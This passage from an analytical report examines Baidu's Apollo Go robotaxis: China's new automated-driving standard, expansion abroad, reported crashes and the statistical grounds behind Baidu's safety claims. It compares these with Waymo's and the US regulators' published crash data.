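The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European industry. This benchmark is sensible but hard to measure, because serious crashes are too rare for a laboratory to establish a crash rate in a few weeks of testing. The laboratory has to choose particular situations and decide what a good driver would do in each, and the result depends heavily on which situations it chooses.

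The standard should cover lost connections. The draft completed in June would have required cars to stop safely without remote help. The final standard requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre when the system has to stop driving, but neither SESEC's summary nor Xinhua's announcement mentions lost connections. Where the car stops matters just as much. A competent driver would not stop in the fast lane of an elevated road because of a lost phone signal, so the competent-driver benchmark, applied strictly, should rule out what many cars did in Wuhan. Jiangmen's local rules explicitly require backup systems that can bring a car to a minimal-risk state when communication fails.

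Whether the standard applies to a robotaxi also depends on its permit. The industry ministry will enforce the standard when approving vehicle models, but many robotaxis have run on local test plates. Shanghai partly closes this gap by requiring cars in commercial service to be in the ministry's product catalogue. If other cities do the same, Apollo Go will have to meet the national standard wherever it wants to charge fares as an ordinary transport business.

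### Abroad

Outside China, Baidu has made the most progress in the Gulf. In January 2026, it received a test permit in Dubai, opened an operations hub there, and began offering driverless rides to the public in Abu Dhabi. Commercial service in Dubai began within about six months of the permit. As in China, the authorities allowed driverless tests before commercial driverless service, but the gap between the two was much shorter.

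Apollo Go's services in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have paused at least once. Gasgoo's *Apollo Go Resumes Fully Driverless Testing and Operations in Dubai and Abu Dhabi*, an item supplied by Apollo Go, announces the restart but gives no date or reason for the pause. It puts Apollo Go's total at 26 cities, which dates the restart to between February and August 2026.

Hong Kong has been more cautious. Apollo Go was still only testing there in late 2026, more than a year and a half after getting its licence. But the testing gave Baidu practice with right-hand-drive cars and traffic on the left, which it needed for Britain.

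Road tests in London began in July 2026, using RT6 cars with a safety operator on board. The first trials are in Brent, a borough with urban and suburban roads, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Baidu is working with Uber and with FREENOW, a European ride-hailing platform that Lyft owns. FREENOW and Apollo Go plan to open rides to the public from 2027. These partners already have passengers in London, so Baidu does not need to persuade people to download an unfamiliar app and can concentrate on the cars.

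The same partners can't bring Apollo Go to the United States, their home market. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule on connected cars that bars the import and sale of vehicles with automated-driving software from Chinese-controlled companies, starting with the 2027 model year. The ban depends on who controls the developer, so a better safety record would not exempt Baidu's software.

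## The safety record and how far it can be checked

### Crashes that reached the press

Outsiders know about Apollo Go's crashes mainly from bystanders' videos and Baidu's statements to reporters. The best-known collision happened on 7 July 2024 at a junction in Wuhan's Hanyang District. A video showed traffic police at the scene and a pedestrian lying in front of the robotaxi, according to gmw.cn's *"Carrot Run" driverless taxi crashed! Official response* (2024). An Apollo Go spokesperson, quoted in Caixin's *Baidu Robotaxi Accident Shines Spotlight on Safety of Unmanned Cars* (2024), said the car had set off on a green light and lightly touched someone crossing against the signal. Baidu also said the person had no obvious external injuries and went to hospital, according to Euronews' *Chinese driverless car hits a person crossing against the light* (2024).

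Chinese social media users largely sided with Baidu, but a pedestrian who breaks the law can still be easy to avoid. People are often in the road when the light changes, so a careful driver looks before pulling away. An expert quoted by Yicai warned at the time that the technology may have trouble with people who ignore traffic rules. Baidu's statements in the press don't include the car's speed or the moment it detected the pedestrian, both of which are needed to judge its driving.

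Police published a much fuller finding on a crash in Wuhan on 5 August 2025, when a taxi driver deliberately sped up and hit an Apollo Go car that was trying to change lanes. The driver had hit another Apollo Go car the same way on 23 July and received 1,900 yuan in compensation. In November, Hubei Daily reported that investigators had obtained the robotaxi's logs and cloud data and found that its system had detected the taxi behind it and kept a safe distance. Police held the taxi driver fully responsible, imposed a 2,000-yuan fine, suspended the driver's licence for three months, and withdrew an earlier ruling on fault as mistaken. The cars' logs can therefore establish who caused a crash, at least when officials obtain them.

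The next day, 6 August, an Apollo Go car fell into a three-metre-deep construction pit in the Yongchuan district of Chongqing. Its only passenger was unhurt and climbed out on a ladder that bystanders lowered. According to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*, witnesses said barricades and warning signs surrounded the roadworks, but it was unclear whether the car had hit the barrier. Menon's *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China* cites Southern Metropolis Daily and Huashang Newspaper for the basic facts.

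No pedestrian or other driver was to blame in this case. If the barriers were in place, the car failed to stop for them. If someone had moved them, the contractor may share the blame, but a self-driving car should still detect that the road ahead is missing. The Standard reports no official finding on the cause.

Some lists of Baidu's accidents include a worse crash that involved another company's robotaxi. On 6 December 2025 a robotaxi run by Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, hit two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. Bystanders and police had to lift the car to free one of them. *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) reports that an industry insider told Caixin it might be the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury.

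Baidu's connection to the Zhuzhou car is plausible but unconfirmed. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, Hello bought robotaxis from Baidu and reportedly used its driving technology, but the digest gets the year of the crash wrong in one place. Zhou and Lin's *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* cites a former employee who said Hello relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology, and reports that Hello considered buying Baidu's maps but did not. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026) names Baidu's RT6 only as the "alleged" system. Police commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, and the results could settle the question if police publish them.

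Anyone can submit a report to that database, but such lists are incomplete. The database's page on Baidu includes the 2024 incident involving a pedestrian, the Zhuzhou crash and the Wuhan outage (which led to at least three collisions), but not the fall into the pit.

### What Baidu claims

On 17 November 2026 Robin Li told the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that the safety record of robotaxis was about ten times that of human drivers. The headline of Gasgoo's report (2026) applies the figure to Apollo Go, but in 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) Li is speaking of driverless taxis in general. Neither report gives any data or specifies what kind of accident Li was counting or which human drivers he was using for comparison.

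Safety comparisons depend heavily on the kind of crash counted. Waymo's latest analysis (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. These figures make Waymo's cars about 17 times safer than human drivers by the first measure and less than six times safer by the second. "Ten times safer" could therefore be too low or too high for the same fleet, depending on the kind of crash it refers to.

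Baidu was already using the tenfold figure in 2025, when Helen Pan, general manager of its autonomous-driving business in the United States, presented slides titled *Reimagining Mobility*. The slides made four safety claims: "10X safer than human drivers", one-fourteenth of the insurance claims of a "human benchmark", zero major accidents, and 170 million kilometres of operation. (The file's web address points to 2021, but the distance and the 15 cities on the slides fit the first half of 2025.) Apollo Go's total distance has more than doubled since then, but Baidu still claims the same tenfold figure, so it looks more like a slogan than a regularly updated measurement.

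The insurance figure is the most specific of the four, but it still lacks most of the detail a reader would need. The slides do not indicate whether the rate is per car or per kilometre, and the two could differ widely because a robotaxi may drive several times as far in a year as a private car. It is also unclear whether the benchmark is private motorists or taxi drivers. Claims are an imperfect measure of crashes, because a large company can pay for minor damage itself instead of claiming.

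The slides do not define "major accident" either. Apollo Go's website repeats the claim for 330 million kilometres, a total the fleet probably reached a few weeks or months after the Wuhan outage. If so, Baidu does not count the outage as a major accident, although at least 100 cars blocked traffic that night and other vehicles ran into some of them.

After the Chongqing fall, Baidu said its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a "liability accident", presumably one for which Apollo Go was legally responsible. That is a much narrower claim than having no accidents, but it still seems inconsistent with the 1,900 yuan that the Wuhan taxi driver had collected two weeks earlier. Perhaps Baidu leaves out small collisions, or someone paid without a ruling against the robotaxi.

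The company's safety page, *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*, lists 300 million kilometres of "safe autonomous driving" but no crash figures. It also cites a World Health Organization report for a figure of 200 to 500 million non-fatal road injuries worldwide each year, while Pan's slides cite the same report for 20 to 50 million.

The only crash rate attributed to Baidu comes from a post on the blog itcanthink, *Baidu and the Global Competition for Robotaxis*, which says Baidu claims one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres. That is about 0.16 per million miles, less than half the 0.35 that the blog gives for Waymo. Airbag deployments are a useful measure because cars record them automatically and counting them doesn't require deciding who was at fault. But cars differ in how hard a hit sets off the airbag, and Chinese and American streets differ in speed and traffic,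 so the comparison does not show that Baidu's system drives better.

The fleet had driven 390 million kilometres by October 2026. At that rate, airbags would have gone off in about 39 crashes, a total that Baidu does not publicise. The press has covered only a handful of crashes of any kind. Either most of the serious collisions never became news or the rate is wrong, and Baidu could resolve this by publishing a list of the crashes.

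Li's "ten times" might come from a comparison like this. If Waymo's 0.35 is 82% below the human rate, the human rate is about 1.9 per million miles, or 12 times Baidu's. But that would compare Chinese robotaxis with American drivers, and Baidu has not said that it did this.

### Fewer figures after the outage

Baidu used to tell investors how many fully driverless rides Apollo Go gave each quarter. Apollo Go gave 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to China Daily, and 3.4 million in the fourth, according to Baidu's results for that quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, traeai's *Baidu's Robotaxi Hits New Record*, an AI-written summary of a Chinese article, gives 3.2 million. The outage happened on the last evening of that quarter, so it can't explain the small fall.

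The robotaxi highlights in Baidu's second-quarter release, published in August, give no ride count and do not mention the outage. Rides had probably dropped sharply, because the Wuhan service was suspended for the whole quarter. The release reports more than 350 million autonomous kilometres, including more than 240 million with no employee in the car, followed by the words "with an outstanding safety record". The February release, published before the outage, used the same words after its distance figures.

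The third-quarter figures reported by 杨 of DoNews include about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the quarter, but no ride count or new total for fully driverless distance. August's total of 240 million kilometres is therefore the latest figure for driving without an employee on board. Fully driverless distance matters most for judging the system, because a safety driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused.

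### What a record without deaths can prove

We assume that nobody has died in a crash involving a fully driverless Apollo Go car. A death would surely count as a "major accident", but Baidu has not defined the term, and no outside body has published an audit. The insider's remark to Caixin about the Zhuzhou crash offers some support for this assumption, at least up to December 2025.

A fleet that carries some risk of fatal crashes can still have no deaths by luck. If deaths happen at random at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in N kilometres is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So after N kilometres without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

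If there were no deaths in 240 million kilometres, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.25 per 100 million kilometres. The American average in recent years has been roughly 0.75, so the cars could still be more dangerous than the average American driver. The American rate would produce an average of 1.8 deaths over that distance, with about a one-in-six chance of none.

To show that the cars' death rate is below a tenth of the American average, Baidu would need to lower the upper limit on that rate to 0.075 deaths per 100 million kilometres. That would take 4 billion kilometres without a death. If the fleet kept driving 34 million kilometres a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would need almost 28 more years, even if every kilometre were fully driverless.

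The American average is a debatable benchmark. It includes country roads and motorways where Apollo Go rarely or never drives, and it counts a death in a two-car collision once, although both cars were involved. Baidu would presumably want to compare its cars with Chinese drivers. If the right human rate were three times as high, 1.3 billion kilometres would be enough, but that is still more than five times the distance the cars had driven without an employee by August 2026.

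The 240 million kilometres also combine several years, two generations of car and many versions of the software, a problem that more driving does not solve. A new driving model may be better than the old one, but the old one's record cannot be credited to it.

Less serious crashes are far more common, so they can provide evidence much sooner. At one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres, 240 million kilometres would produce about 24. With 24 events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one per 7 million kilometres to one per 16 million. That is precise enough to show a tenfold advantage over human drivers, if one exists and there is a good estimate of the human rate on the same streets. Apollo Go has driven far enough to test Li's claim for airbag crashes, but outsiders don't have the list of crashes.

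### What Waymo has to publish, and what it chooses to

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 220 million driverless miles, or about 354 million kilometres, through March 2026. Apollo Go's driverless total in August was about two-thirds of that. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts every crash regardless of fault. Besides the two results above, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

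Each choice addresses a weakness in Baidu's claims. Local benchmarks avoid comparing city taxis with drivers on country roads. Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about liability and includes cases where a robotaxi brakes so oddly that someone hits it from behind. Separate figures for serious injuries, airbags and all injuries show whether the result depends on a convenient definition.

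Waymo's safety hub explains the human benchmarks, which are for ordinary streets. An earlier version of the hub breaks the driverless distance down by city and says that Waymo updates the data in line with the crash-reporting schedule of NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. However, Waymo does the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the question remains open even in the United States, and that there are better ways to reduce road deaths. Sceptics can at least examine and dispute Waymo's method, which they cannot do for Baidu's "ten times" claim because no method is available.

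American authorities also publish information that a company might prefer to keep private. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated-driving systems, some of them minor. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a January 2026 report of a Waymo car colliding with a pickup truck in Los Angeles at 2 mph while parking. Nobody was hurt, and a test driver had already taken over from the software. The public version omits the exact day and street but gives the speed, the sequence of events and whether the system was driving. California's motor-vehicle department separately publishes individual crash forms with the date, time and vehicle.

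An independent body may also investigate a serious case. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old pupil crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica. Less than six weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), including a map of the paths the car and the child took. A similar map of the Hanyang junction would help show whether the Apollo Go car could have avoided the pedestrian in 2024. Chinese officials can demand the data needed to draw one, but the rules do not require them to publish it.

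### Baidu's old California figures

Baidu once had to publish test data in California too. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when a human driver has to take control. In 2019 Baidu's four cars drove 108,300 miles with six disengagements, the lowest rate of any company that year, according to TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self-driving report* (2020). That was one every 18,050 miles, compared with one every 13,219 for Waymo, whose 153 cars drove 1.45 million miles.

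Some Chinese media celebrated a victory over Waymo. Experts quoted in SCMP's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?* said the numbers did not mean much. Baidu's cars had six disengagements. At Waymo's rate, they would have had about eight over the same distance, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

Baidu's rate had also fallen 88-fold in a single year, from 4.86 per 1,000 miles to 0.055. Baidu credited the rapid expansion of its testing over the previous three years. The software is unlikely to have become 88 times safer in that time, and easier routes or a different approach by the safety drivers could produce the same drop.

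Even with more data, disengagements would be a poor measure of safety. A company can lower its rate by testing on quiet streets. A safety driver who takes over early makes the test safer but raises the count, while waiting too long keeps the count low until there is a crash. The measure also no longer applies once there is no safety driver in the car. The nearest equivalent would be how often remote staff have to step in per thousand kilometres, which Baidu did not include in the robotaxi highlights of its February or August releases.
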